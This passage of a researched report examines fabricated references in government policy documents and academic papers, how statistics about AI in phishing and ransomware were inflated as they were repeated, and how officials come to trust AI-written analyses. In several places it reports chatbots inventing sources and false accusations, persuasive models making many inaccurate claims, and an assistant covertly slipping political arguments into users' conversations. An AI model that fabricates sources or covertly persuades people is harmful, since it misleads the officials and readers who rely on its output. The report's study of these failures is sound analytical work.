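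One of the false references in the Newfoundland education plan is to a film called *Schoolyard Games*, which does not exist but appears as a sample entry in a university's guide to writing references. A language model could have learned the entry from the guide, but a person could also have copied it into a list and forgotten to replace it. This uncertainty shows why the plan's grade is only "inferred".

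For the Australian submission, the academics had used Google's Bard chatbot, which generated accusations that the firms were involved in scandals that never happened. These errors were in the text rather than the references, so checking only the reference list could easily have missed them.

### Who found the errors

Outsiders discovered every case in the table, and researchers outside the agency found ENISA's errors. None of the institutions caught its own mistakes before publication. But when an official deletes a false reference from a draft, nobody hears about it, so these cases can't show that internal checking usually fails.

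Checking the references beforehand would have taken little time. At a generous five minutes per reference, one person could have looked up all 67 in the South African draft in under six hours. Clicking on ENISA's 492 footnotes at half a minute each would have taken about four hours. The journalists and researchers needed no inside information and hardly any technical skill. In South Africa, the most useful step was emailing journal editors.

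Even a partial check would have had a fair chance. Suppose an official had picked ten of South Africa's 67 references at random. The official would have missed the problem only if all six known false ones were among the 57 left unchecked, and the probability of that is

(57 × 56 × 55 × 54 × 53 × 52) / (67 × 66 × 65 × 64 × 63 × 62) ≈ 0.36.

Looking up ten references, which takes less than an hour, had a 64% chance of exposing at least one false reference. For ENISA's report the chance is about 42%, because a smaller share of its footnotes were faulty.

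Malatsi has since conceded the point, saying "We didn't interrogate the bibliography" (quoted in the title of Whitehead, 2026). His explanation is believable, because a minister or a cabinet committee reads a draft for what it proposes, and each reviewer can reasonably assume that someone earlier checked the references.

All three organizations described AI's role as small when they admitted using it. South Africa's officials said they used ChatGPT for "editing", ENISA said it used AI for "minor editorial revisions", and Deloitte's Canadian branch said it used AI only to support a small number of citations. Nobody outside these organizations can check such statements, and each organization has a reason to describe AI's role as small. But even a small role can introduce false references, because a person can write every sentence of a report and then ask a chatbot to supply or reformat the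 sources.

### Does a false footnote discredit the conclusion?

South Africa's communications department said that the false references did not affect the substance of its document. The US health department said much the same about the children's health report, and Deloitte stood by its findings in Australia and Canada.

This defence is partly right. A true conclusion stays true even if its footnote is false, and South Africa's draft could survive the loss of some references. It was based on a policy framework the government issued in August 2024. Fasken, a law firm, expected the general direction to stay about the same after the draft was withdrawn, because that framework was still in place. Many of the draft's proposals were also choices about institutions. Whether a country should have an AI ethics board depends on its laws, its budget and what its citizens want, so an article in the *Journal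 of African Law* could inform that choice but not settle it.

Malatsi offered a weaker argument for keeping the content. He told Parliament that much of it "had not been widely contested" before the false references came to light, according to *Government sets target for ‘revised’ AI policy* (Mzekandaba, 2026). But the draft had been public for only two weeks of a two-month comment period, so most people who might have objected had probably not finished reading it.

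To accept the defence, readers have to trust the authors about their sources, on which the authors have already proved unreliable. A reference allows a sceptical reader to test a claim without relying on the person who made it. If the cited work does not exist, the reader can't tell whether the claim came from evidence the author failed to cite, general knowledge, or a chatbot's guess. Fourie told News24 that doubts would now extend to the credibility of the entire document.

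An example with invented numbers shows how much a fabricated reference should lower a reader's trust in the rest of a document. Suppose that 80% of policy documents are careful and 20% are careless, and that 1% of the careful ones and 30% of the careless ones contain a fabricated reference. Then 0.8% of all documents are careful and contain one (0.8 × 0.01), while 6% are careless and contain one (0.2 × 0.3). If a reader finds a fabricated reference, the chance that the document is careless is therefore 6 / 6.8, or 88%, up from 20%. If 5% of the claims in careful documents and 20% of those in careless ones are wrong, the expected share of wrong claims rises from 8% to about 18%. On these assumptions, the discovery is a reason to doubt the document's substance, because it more than doubles the expected number of errors, but not to distrust everything in it, because more than four-fifths of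 the claims are still likely to be right.

The type of claim also matters. The grant programme in *Hennepin County* has two tiers, and Congress reserved the larger one, with 75% of the money, for programmes "proven effective through rigorous evaluation". The health department required body literacy in both tiers while conceding in its notice that there was a "near absence" of standards for teaching it. Cooper accepted that the department could hold its own views on teen pregnancy, but it could not impose unreasonable or unexplained conditions on grants. The law required evidence here, so arguing that the conclusion might be true anyway would not meet that requirement.

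A capability claim about an AI model is closer to this case than to that of South Africa's ethics board. If a briefing states that a model can break into a hospital's network, the truth of that claim depends entirely on what happened when somebody tested the model. Few officials can run the test themselves, so without the reference they have no basis for judging the claim.

Replacing false references afterwards does not fully repair the damage, because one can find a real source for almost any position after writing it. In Deloitte's corrected report, Rudge noticed that several new references had in places replaced a single invented one, which suggested to him that the original claim had not come from any particular source. South Africa's expert panel has a better mandate, since it must not only recommend "verified, published sources to replace fictitious citations" but also judge whether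 each position is sound and identify those that need revision or removal. If it removes some, that will be decent evidence that it based its conclusions on the sources.

### What the cases cannot show

Nobody knows what share of official documents contain false references. Calculating it would require a count of all the documents checked, including those with no false references, and no such count accompanies the known cases. Journalists choose documents that are already in the news, and a government AI policy with AI-generated references is especially newsworthy. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) gathers five government cases and shows that the problem occurs in several countries, but collections like this can't establish whether it affects one document in fifty or one in five thousand.

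Researchers have tried to estimate how often academic papers contain false citations. The Next Web cites a study in *Nature* in which 2.6% of papers from 2025 had at least one potentially hallucinated citation, up from 0.3% in 2024. It says that, at this rate, more than 110,000 of the year's roughly seven million publications would be affected. But 2.6% of seven million is 182,000, so the article must have left out a step or mixed two different estimates. GPTZero checked more than 4,000 papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and found false citations in at least 53, or roughly 1.3%. The rate in official documents could be higher or lower. They go through more layers of approval, but academic reviewers are more likely to know the literature and notice an unfamiliar paper.

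South Africa's Department of Home Affairs could show how common false references are in one ministry's policy documents. Its lawyers are to check every policy document since November 2022, not just the suspicious ones, which would provide a count the other cases lack. That count would be useful only if the department publishes the number of documents without false references as well as the number with them.

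The cases also provide very little direct evidence about analyses of frontier models. Three of the ten described here, counting ENISA's two reports as one, concern AI or cybersecurity, and none is known to involve a false reference about the capabilities or architecture of a frontier model. The five South African titles that News24 printed are about regulation, rights and ethics, and the ENISA link was about Russian hackers. KPMG's report comes closest, because a study of how organizations use AI may well include claims about what AI can do.

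One possible explanation for that zero is that fabricated references are less common in writing on frontier models, where the main sources are a few system cards and evaluators' reports that specialists know well. Another is that people haven't looked, since much of this analysis consists of internal briefings that no journalist will ever see. The second seems more likely, given how poorly language models recall recent papers.

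## How a weak claim about AI gains authority as it is repeated

A claim can begin with a real measurement and change as people repeat it. Scientists distorted claims this way long before language models existed. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) traced one medical belief through the papers that discussed it and found that much of its authority came from how researchers cited one another.

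### How citation turned a belief into a fact

Inclusion body myositis is a muscle-wasting disease. Many researchers believed that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein better known from Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures the fibres. Greenberg collected 242 papers on the subject. Four papers, all from one laboratory, had original data that supported the belief. Six others had data that weakened or contradicted it, including two from the same laboratory. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten.

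Most of the growth in support came from papers with no data of their own. Greenberg counted citation paths, or chains of citations from one paper to the next. If ten papers cite a review and the review cites four data papers, those 14 citations create 40 paths from the ten papers to the data. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold and supportive paths grew 777-fold. Of all the paths, 95% passed through four review papers by a single research group.

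Greenberg named the distortions he found:

- **Citation bias** is ignoring papers whose findings conflict with the claim.
- **Amplification** is supporting the claim with papers that contain no data on it.
- **Citation diversion** is citing a paper but changing what it means.
- **Citation transmutation** is turning a hypothesis into a fact merely by citing it.
- **Dead end citation** is citing a paper that does not address the claim at all.
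- **Back door invention** is passing off conference abstracts as peer-reviewed papers.
- **Title invention** is announcing results in a title that the paper does not report.

In one case of diversion, a paper found no β amyloid in three of five patients and only a "few fibres" containing it in the other two. Three later papers cited this as confirmation of the belief. Within ten years, those three citations had grown into 7,848 supportive paths.

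The distortions also reached people deciding how to spend public money. Greenberg obtained nine funded grant proposals under US freedom of information law, and eight contained biased or invented support. Some used that support directly to justify the funding request.

Greenberg did not test whether the belief was true. He chose it because it mattered to his own specialty, so his study can't show how common such cases are. But researchers have found similar patterns elsewhere. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a network of studies on removing tumours that have spread to the lungs, in which believers in the operation cited each other heavily but only twice cited a paper that questioned it. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* traces figures about food and water through thousands of documents and looks for citation chains that end in a document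 that gives no source or never made the claim.

### How many retellings a claim survives

Measured rates of human misquotation provide a baseline for judging language models. Greenberg's study contains two, both from small samples. One part of the belief was that β amyloid builds up before other signs of the disease appear. Of the 37 citations supporting this, nine (24%) led to papers that contained nothing about the timing. In the grant proposals, two of the 23 citations to original data (9%) changed the cited paper's meaning. Neither figure is a general error rate for scientists, and even if the 37 citations were a random sample, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 13% to 40%.

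If each restatement keeps a claim's meaning with probability *q*, the meaning is intact after *k* restatements with probability *q*^*k*. A dead-end rate of 24% gives *q* = 28/37 ≈ 0.76, and a diversion rate of 9% gives *q* = 21/23 ≈ 0.91.

| Restatements | Claim survives if *q* = 0.76 | Claim survives if *q* = 0.91 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 91% |
| 2 | 57% | 83% |
| 3 | 43% | 76% |
| 5 | 25% | 63% |

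At the higher error rate, a claim is more likely than not to have changed by the third restatement. Using the dead end rate as *q* can overstate how often claims change, because a writer can cite the wrong paper and still state the claim correctly.

The formula also assumes that each writer reads only the previous document and makes mistakes independently, but real mistakes are often shared. Because 95% of the paths run through four reviews, a misreading in one review could affect most of the literature, and a careful review could protect it. Writers can also go back to the original evidence, which shortens the chain to a single step no matter how many documents lie between.

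Language models now write some of these restatements. The best of the five research tools compared earlier, Claude Opus 4.5, cited pages that supported its facts 77% of the time.

### A phishing figure that returned to its source

In March 2025, KnowBe4, a company that sells email security software and staff training, said in a press release that "82.6% of all phishing emails analyzed exhibited some use of AI" (KnowBe4, 2025). Phishing emails trick people into revealing passwords or opening malicious files.

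KnowBe4's *Phishing Threat Trends Report* (2025) uses emails from the company's own filter, KnowBe4 Defend, dated 15 September 2024 to 14 February 2025. Customers add Defend to their existing protection, so the sample may contain fewer of the crude messages that other filters stop. The report does not give the total number of emails, define "use of AI" or explain how anyone detected it. Some of the uses had nothing to do with persuasive writing. In one attack, criminals padded a malicious file with AI-generated text to confuse security scanners.

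Other figures in the report make the 82.6% harder to interpret. KnowBe4 calls phishing "polymorphic" when criminals send a series of nearly identical emails with small differences, such as random characters at the end of the subject line. It found such features in 76.4% of phishing attacks in 2024. It also found AI use in 90.9% of polymorphic emails, compared with 73.8% of all phishing emails that year. Together, these figures imply that AI use among the remaining emails was only about 18%:

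(73.8 − 0.764 × 90.9) / 0.236 ≈ 18.

A simple script can add random characters to a subject line without any AI. If KnowBe4 treated such variation as a sign of AI, its figure partly measures bulk mailing. Criminals who send large batches may also use AI more. The report's chart of polymorphic emails adds to the uncertainty. Its highest monthly value is 74.3%, which is lower than the report's overall yearly share, and this is impossible if both cover the same emails. The chart may cover only mass-mailed "commodity" attacks, for which the yearly figure was 57.49%.

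In October 2025, ENISA used KnowBe4's finding in its annual threat survey. In Section 4.5, ENISA presents the finding fairly carefully, keeping the dates, adding "reportedly", and linking to KnowBe4's report in footnote 70. The executive summary makes a much broader claim and has no footnote.

| Where | Wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| KnowBe4's press release, March 2025 | "82.6% of all phishing emails analyzed" | |
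| ENISA, section 4.5, October 2025 | "over 80% of all phishing emails identified" | The vendor appears only in a footnote |
| ENISA, executive summary | "more than 80 percent of observed social engineering activity worldwide" | One filter's emails become all social engineering everywhere |
| KnowBe4's blog, 17 October 2025 | The same words as ENISA's summary | The source is now ENISA |

Social engineering covers any trick that persuades people to give up information or access, including phone calls and fake job interviews. An email filter can't measure how often those tricks involve AI.

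ENISA's summary also changed the unit being counted from emails to "AI-supported phishing campaigns". If two campaigns use AI and send 400 emails each, while eight do not and send 25 each, AI-supported campaigns account for 80% of the emails but 20% of the campaigns.

KnowBe4's *Phishing Remains the Top Initial Access Vector in Cyberattacks Across Europe* (2025) quotes the broad version and credits it to ENISA, without mentioning that the number came from KnowBe4. A reader who found both the vendor's report and the blog post could reasonably think that an EU agency had confirmed the vendor's finding. Both documents rely on the same measurement, a pattern Greenberg would call amplification.

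Trade publications also repeated the figure, with varying accuracy. Cyber Daily's *AI-powered phishing attacks rose sharply in the last 6 months* (2025) changes "some use of AI" to "AI-generated elements". The headline of Security Today's *82 Percent of Phishing Emails Used AI* (2025) drops both "some" and "analyzed", and rounds 82.6 down to 82. But Security Affairs' *Reading the ENISA Threat Landscape 2025 report* quotes the full sentence from section 4.5, including the qualifications that the report's summary leaves out.

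ENISA edited the survey's references in December 2025 and January 2026, after researchers had found false footnotes in its reports. The broad sentence is still in version 1.2. It has no link, so an editor checking links would have had no reason to change it. KnowBe4 has meanwhile produced a newer number, reported in Security MEA's *Knowbe4 Reports 86% of Phishing Attacks are Now AI-Driven*. The headline's "AI-driven" is a much stronger description than "some use of AI".

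### How eight labels became 80% of ransomware

A second 80% figure concerned ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, an April 2025 working paper by Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, examined 2,811 ransomware attacks from 2023 and 2024 and attributed 2,272 of them (80.83%) to "AI-enabled Threat Actors". Two of the four researchers worked at MIT Sloan, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's business school, and two at Safe Security, a company that sells AI-driven software for managing cyber risk.

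Siegel and colleagues calculated the percentage by labelling certain criminal groups as users of AI and counting every attack by those groups. It does not mean that anyone found AI in 2,272 attacks. If one member of a group had used a chatbot to translate a ransom note, all of its attacks could have counted. The paper lists eight groups as examples, and their attacks add up to exactly 2,272, so the whole figure depends on those eight labels.

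| Group | Attacks | Source listed for the group |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | US government advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | US government advisory |
| Akira | 314 | A web page warning of AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
| ALPHV/BlackCat | 189 | US government advisory |
| BlackBasta | 155 | US government advisory |
| Cactus | 93 | A security company's account of stopping an attack |
| DragonForce | 84 | A notice about an attack on one company |
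| FunkSec | 74 | Research on a group "powered by AI" |

The advisories came from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. None of them mentions AI, according to *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* (Gooding, 2025). Removing the four groups with CISA advisories, which account for 1,707 attacks, lowers the share from 81% to 20%. The warning cited for Akira is about 2025, which makes it poor evidence about 2023 and 2024. Removing Akira as well leaves 9%. FunkSec, the only group whose listed source has a title describing it as an AI user, accounts for less than 3%. These lower figures show how little of the 80.83% had visible support, but they aren't estimates of the true share, since a group may use AI without an advisory mentioning it.

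As with ENISA's survey, the claim became stronger within a single document. The body of the working paper attributes attacks to groups that use AI, but its executive summary says that AI "drives 80% of the ransomware attacks", and its subtitle calls the attacks "AI-Driven". The paper had therefore dropped the distinction between attacks by groups that use AI and attacks driven by AI before anyone else repeated the number.

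Others then repeated the stronger version. In September, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that the attacks "were powered by artificial intelligence" and that the statistic "isn't theoretical". MIT Sloan's own blog ran the headline "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence", according to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*.

Late in October, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont called the paper "absolutely ridiculous". He said it labelled almost every major ransomware group as an AI user without evidence, and that he monitored many of these groups and knew the claim was wrong. He also objected that it treated Emotet, a malware operation defunct for years, as driven by AI. The paper also wrongly presents WannaCry and NotPetya, two outbreaks from 2017, as AI-powered. Marcus Hutchins, another well-known security researcher,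 agreed. He burst out laughing at the title and, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*, laughed harder when he read the methods.

Gooding also notes the paper's commercial ties. MIT Sloan's cybersecurity programme is a consortium in which companies pay to collaborate on working papers, and this paper's conclusion recommends the kind of product that Safe Security sells. These ties do not make the paper's figure wrong, but the university's name made the paper look like independent, peer-reviewed research. Readers could not judge the figure for themselves because the paper included neither the dataset nor a definition of "AI-enabled". MIT had taken the paper offline by 31 October.

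Gooding contrasts the paper with ENISA's survey, which she presents as a more sober account of how criminals use AI. She is right that the survey does not support the ransomware figure. But the survey's summary contains another unsupported figure, 80%, also derived from a security vendor, so even a sceptical reader who turned from the paper to the survey could have formed a similar false impression.

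Beaumont went further and said he had never seen an "AI ransomware" incident. That was useful to know in October 2025, but models have improved a great deal since then, so anyone who repeats it to describe attackers in December 2026 may be out of date.

Retracting a paper also leaves the articles based on it in place. *Propagation of errors in citation networks* examines the citations to a 2012 paper in *Nature* that the journal retracted in February 2014. Some 19 months later, the senior author's personal website still listed the paper without mentioning the retraction. A retracted paper can no longer serve as evidence for its findings, but the findings may still be true. Two later papers suggested that those of the 2012 paper might have been right.

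There is no evidence that a language model generated either 80% figure. ENISA has admitted some use of AI, so a model could have written the broad sentence in its summary, but a person condensing an 87-page report in a hurry could have too. Both chains consist of ordinary human steps: a vendor with something to sell, a summary bolder than the text, and writers who did not check the data.

### False references in scientific papers

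Language models make this problem worse by adding false material to the research that analysts start from. Two studies from 2026 measured how often scientific papers cite nonexistent works.

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They searched for each title in two large research catalogues and matched 95.1% of the references. They then used a language model to help remove non-academic works and repair garbled titles. Finally, they looked up the remaining references in Google Scholar.

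Some real works fail such a search, so Zhao and colleagues estimated fabrications from the rise in the unmatched share after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The share had been fairly stable until then. If it rose from 0.5% to 0.9%, for example, they would attribute the extra 0.4 percentage points to language models. The method estimates how many references are false without identifying which ones.

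| Archive | Subjects | Papers checked | Estimated false references, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Mathematics, physics, computing | 1,465,145 | 0.39% |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 261,928 | 0.21% |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | 421,698 | 1.91% |
| PubMed Central | Biomedical journals | 374,807 | 0.27% |

Zhao and colleagues projected the trend to the end of the year and estimated 146,932 false references in these archives in 2025. The true number is probably higher, because they counted only nonexistent titles, not real works cited with the wrong authors or for claims they don't support. Apart from the timing, one piece of evidence for blaming language models is that papers whose wording suggested heavier AI use also had more false references.

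SSRN's rate, nearly five times arXiv's, matters most for policy because SSRN covers law and the social sciences. Zhao and colleagues reject the idea that a few bad papers are responsible, and their data generally support them, because most of the affected papers have only a small share of false references. SSRN may be a partial exception, since the proportion of its papers with no match for at least half their references rose by about two percentage points. If those papers have reference lists of average length, they alone would account for about one percentage point of the 1.91%.

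Reviewers miss most of the false references. On arXiv, whose moderators screen submissions without systematically checking references, an estimated 78.8% of the false references got through. Zhao and colleagues also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their journal versions, which still contained 85.3% of the false references. If both rates applied to the same set of papers, about two-thirds of the false references would survive both stages (0.788 × 0.853 ≈ 0.67).

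The other study, *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026), examined all 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 editions of ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading AI conferences on language processing. Software extracted about 740,000 references, selected those that pointed to the field's main archives, and flagged those whose titles had no close match. The researchers then checked by hand the 2,950 papers with flagged references and counted a paper as soon as they confirmed one false reference.

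They found 20 affected papers from 2024 (0.28% of papers) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%). At EMNLP 2025, the most recent of the conferences, the share was 3.7%. These percentages are much higher than arXiv's 0.39% partly because one false reference is enough for a paper to count as affected, and the average paper had about 42 references.

The share of affected papers was relatively high in some of the newest research areas, including AI agents and the safety and alignment of language models. Sakai and colleagues suggest that conferences may struggle to find qualified reviewers for new topics. These are also the subjects on which officials most need technical advice about frontier models.

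Rounded, these percentages match the figures for false citations in academic papers in The Next Web's article about South Africa's AI policy. They are probably the same figures. If so, a result for three language-processing conferences had become a statement about scientific papers in general by the time it reached that article.

### How a false reference comes to look real

Sakai and colleagues found direct evidence that false references spread. One paper in their sample cites "Distraction-based attack prompts: An effective jailbreaking method for LLMs", supposedly from ACL 2024. (Jailbreaking means getting a model to ignore its safety rules.) No such paper appeared at the conference, and the researchers could find nothing with a similar title. Google Scholar nevertheless had an entry for it, and at least one other paper cited it. An analyst briefing a minister on whether safety rules hold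 could find that entry and conclude that the paper exists.

In another case, databases listed a real paper with incorrect details, and hundreds of later papers repeated the mistake. Sakai and colleagues therefore advise against punishing authors automatically, since an author may have imported a false reference from a database or with reference-management software.

Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for publications that don't exist but already appear in other papers' reference lists. They accepted a reference as valid if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited a work with the same title, so a fabricated reference that enough people had copied would pass as real. Their estimate could therefore miss the fabricated references that had spread furthest.

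Language models may also pick up these references. Developers often train models on openly available papers, including many in the archives that Zhao and colleagues studied, and some research tools fetch references directly from the affected databases. Models tend to recall heavily cited papers best, so they might also recall a false reference more easily if it has been widely copied. Nobody has yet measured how often this happens.

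## Why officials and defence analysts accept such analyses

A false reference does little harm until a reader believes the claim attached to it. The largest experiments on why people believe AI-written text have tested members of the public who are paid to take online surveys. Fewer studies have involved officials, and most of those asked officials what they thought of such text, not whether they could find its mistakes.

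### What references do to trust

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether references make people trust a chatbot more. In March 2024, 303 online participants each typed ten questions of their choice into a website, which passed them to ChatGPT and showed an answer of up to three sentences. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some saw answers with no references, some with one and some with five. For 87 of the 197 who saw references, the links came from other people's questions and were unrelated to the answer.

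Answers scored an average of 7.73 with no references, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The last two figures are too close to tell apart, so a single reference gave nearly all the benefit.

According to the abstract, the increase in trust "held true even when the citations were random", but the paper's regression only weakly supports this. Relevant references raised an answer's rating by 0.39 points. Answers with irrelevant references were rated 0.27 points lower than those with relevant ones, or about 0.13 points higher than answers with no references. A gap that small could be due to chance, especially because the analysis treats some 3,000 ratings from 303 people as independent. It is safer to conclude that participants trusted answers with irrelevant references about as much as answers with none.

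Participants rarely looked at the sources. They could see a reference's web address by moving the mouse over its number. Of the 197 participants, 83 did so at least once, but they did it for only 193 of 1,976 answers (10%). They gave those answers lower ratings, but this doesn't show that looking lowers trust, because people who already doubt an answer have more reason to look. Participants who had looked at an irrelevant link did not trust the next answers any less. The study recorded only mouse movements, so it can't show what happens when someone opens a source and finds that it doesn't support the answer.

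It is reasonable to trust human authors more when they cite sources, because citing a source is some evidence of care: the author risks embarrassment if someone looks it up and finds that it doesn't support the claim. The same habit can mislead readers when a language model wrote the text, because a model generates references as easily as any other text and has no reputation to lose.

### Many facts, some of them wrong

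In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Each model was told to argue for a particular position, and participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

The researchers tried eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the participant's moral values. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with an additional shift of about 0.3 points.

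But the models that made the most claims also tended to be less accurate. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals (a correlation of 0.84), judged 81% of all claims accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 78% under other instructions and 62% when it had to use facts and evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive model, training and instructions:

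| | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in points | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |
| Inaccurate claims per conversation | 0.9 | 6.6 |

The inaccurate claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors look more like a side effect of making so many claims. This is still a problem for a policy office, because a reader who can't check 22 claims may be convinced by the number of them.

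A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), supports the idea that quantity matters. It pitted AI models against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and the models moved opinions by 4.6 points more. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held a model to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. The models' advantage was also slightly larger with participants who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, compared with 5.4).

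Officials read documents more often than they argue with chatbots, and documents are less persuasive than conversations. In the *Science* study, a 200-word AI-written message moved opinions by about 7 points, compared with about 10 for a conversation with the same model.

Effects in daily life may be much smaller. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants used an AI assistant that slipped in arguments for or against a universal basic income whenever a conversation touched on related subjects. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found no correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour, such as signing petitions. A ten-point shift in a survey is therefore poor evidence that an official would decide differently.

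### What officials think of AI-written briefs

Officials say they distrust analysis written entirely by AI. In *GenAI*, Burlacu asked 813 Italian policymakers to choose between summaries of evidence that differed in cost, delivery time and who had produced them. They strongly disliked summaries written by AI alone, even when these were cheaper and faster. They preferred summaries produced by AI with expert review to those produced by either AI or experts alone, and accepted AI more readily when Burlacu described the model as validated for the task.

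These preferences protect officials only if they know how a document was produced. A think tank may not disclose that it used AI to write a paper, and "expert review" may mean a review like South Africa's, in which nobody looked up the references.

For *Man vs. machine* (2026), Keenan, Karachiwalla and colleagues recruited 366 people in 11 countries through a food policy institute, including policymakers, academics, donors and aid workers. Each person read a blog post about research, written by either a researcher or GPT-4, with a statement about its authorship that was sometimes false. Readers rated the AI posts slightly lower, and telling them that AI was involved nearly cancelled the difference, but both effects were small enough to be due to chance. Readers were about equally likely to say they would follow up the research whether a researcher or GPT-4 had written the post. An assistant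 had checked the AI posts for glaring errors and found none, so the experiment can't show whether readers would have noticed any.

AI did worse in some earlier tests. In Safaei and Longo's *The End of the Policy Analyst?*, retired senior public servants judged briefing notes, and the AI-written ones were not useful without human editing. For *Loquacity and Visible Emotion*, Biancotti and Camassa (2023) had ChatGPT write a brief for the board of the Bank of Italy, and they warned that it needed a lot of expert supervision and could be superficial. In a trial for Australia's financial regulator, blind assessors scored human-written summaries significantly higher than AI-written ones, according to Landymore's *Government Test Finds That AI Wildly Underperforms Compared to Human Employees*.

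All these tests used early models, so the ratings are a poor guide to what officials would think of current models' output. As models write better, officials may also find weak analysis harder to recognise. Keenan and colleagues explain this with an argument from economics. Readers can't see how good a piece of research is, so they judge it partly by the effort that went into presenting it, and AI lets people present work well with little effort.

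An invented example shows how much AI could weaken polish as a sign of careful work. Suppose that half of all briefings rest on careful work, and that 90% of the careful ones look polished but only 20% of the careless ones do. A polished briefing then has a 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 82% chance of being careful. If AI makes 90% of the careless briefings look polished too, that chance falls to 50%, the same as for briefings overall, so polish no longer helps a reader identify careful work.

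### Deadlines, reviewers and settled positions

Policy offices also work under conditions, most obviously a lack of time, that make a fluent report with references hard to turn down. In 2024, the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that began inside the UK government, wrote two rapid evidence reviews on how the spread of technology affects British growth, one with AI tools and one without. The review without AI took 117.75 hours, or about three working weeks for one person (PublicTechnology, 2025). An aide who needs an answer by tomorrow doesn't have that long, so without a chatbot's report they may have no review at all.

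Most policy offices have few people who could spot a technical error. Someone who knows how AI models are tested would ask which model, tools and success rate a claim about coding ability was based on. A generalist is more likely to judge an analysis by its references, the institution's name and whether the argument makes sense. Reviewers also tend to check the argument rather than the sources. A lawyer, for example, looks for legal problems, and a finance ministry looks at costs.

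Officials who have already settled on a position are also under pressure to accept analyses that support it. They may ask a chatbot for evidence in favour of a decision they have to defend, rather than ask whether it is right. The models in the *Science* study could argue for whichever position the researchers assigned them. An answer can be one-sided even when all its sources are real. The two British reviews drew on 38 references between them and shared only four, although the Behavioural Insights Team considered both sets credible. With so many credible sources available, a writer can often find some that support a conclusion and leave out the rest.

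The same may be true of the public. Participants in a study by Ding and colleagues gave higher trust ratings to answers to political questions, perhaps because they had worded the questions to fit what they already believed. The researchers did not test that explanation.

Governments accepted weakly sourced analysis long before chatbots existed. The Cipher Brief notes that US intelligence assessments of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction helped justify the 2003 invasion. Congressional reviews later found that the sourcing was more questionable than intelligence officers had realised or communicated.

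### Chatbots in defence and intelligence

The clearest public figure on chatbot use in this field is that thousands of US intelligence analysts use Osiris, a tool built by the CIA. This figure doesn't show how often they rely on the tool or how much of its text reaches finished reports, and it excludes the armed forces and US allies. George says US policy favours faster adoption, with separate rules for civilian agencies and defence.

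Some of the best-known military AI systems are not chatbots. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes one of them, the US military's Maven Smart System, which analyses images and other data to identify targets. US Central Command reportedly used it extensively in the war against Iran. That shows how willing the military is to use AI under pressure, but it is poor evidence about who writes the military's analyses.

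AI-generated judgements can also reach legislators directly. In July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran an exercise about a Taiwan crisis with members of two congressional committees. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes how the politicians played the US government while an AI agent, trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, played China's. Participants could easily have formed a firm impression of how China would behave, based partly on the agent's choices.

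Kahn and colleagues also tested how future officers respond to bad advice from AI. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tails. They then usually received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022.

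When the AI's advice was wrong and the picture was clear enough to show it, cadets followed the advice an estimated 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the public. The paper also gives lower figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, which seem to be shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. It reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this probably includes people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change, because the number of trials analysed is close to the total number with AI advice.

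The cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser's description mentioned extensive testing (8.5% of trials) than when it described the adviser as still undergoing tests (4.6%). Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-judged trust. But they had assigned right and wrong advice at random under both descriptions, so the cadets' response, though sensible, could not help them in this experiment. Burlacu's policymakers responded in much the same way to the word "validated".

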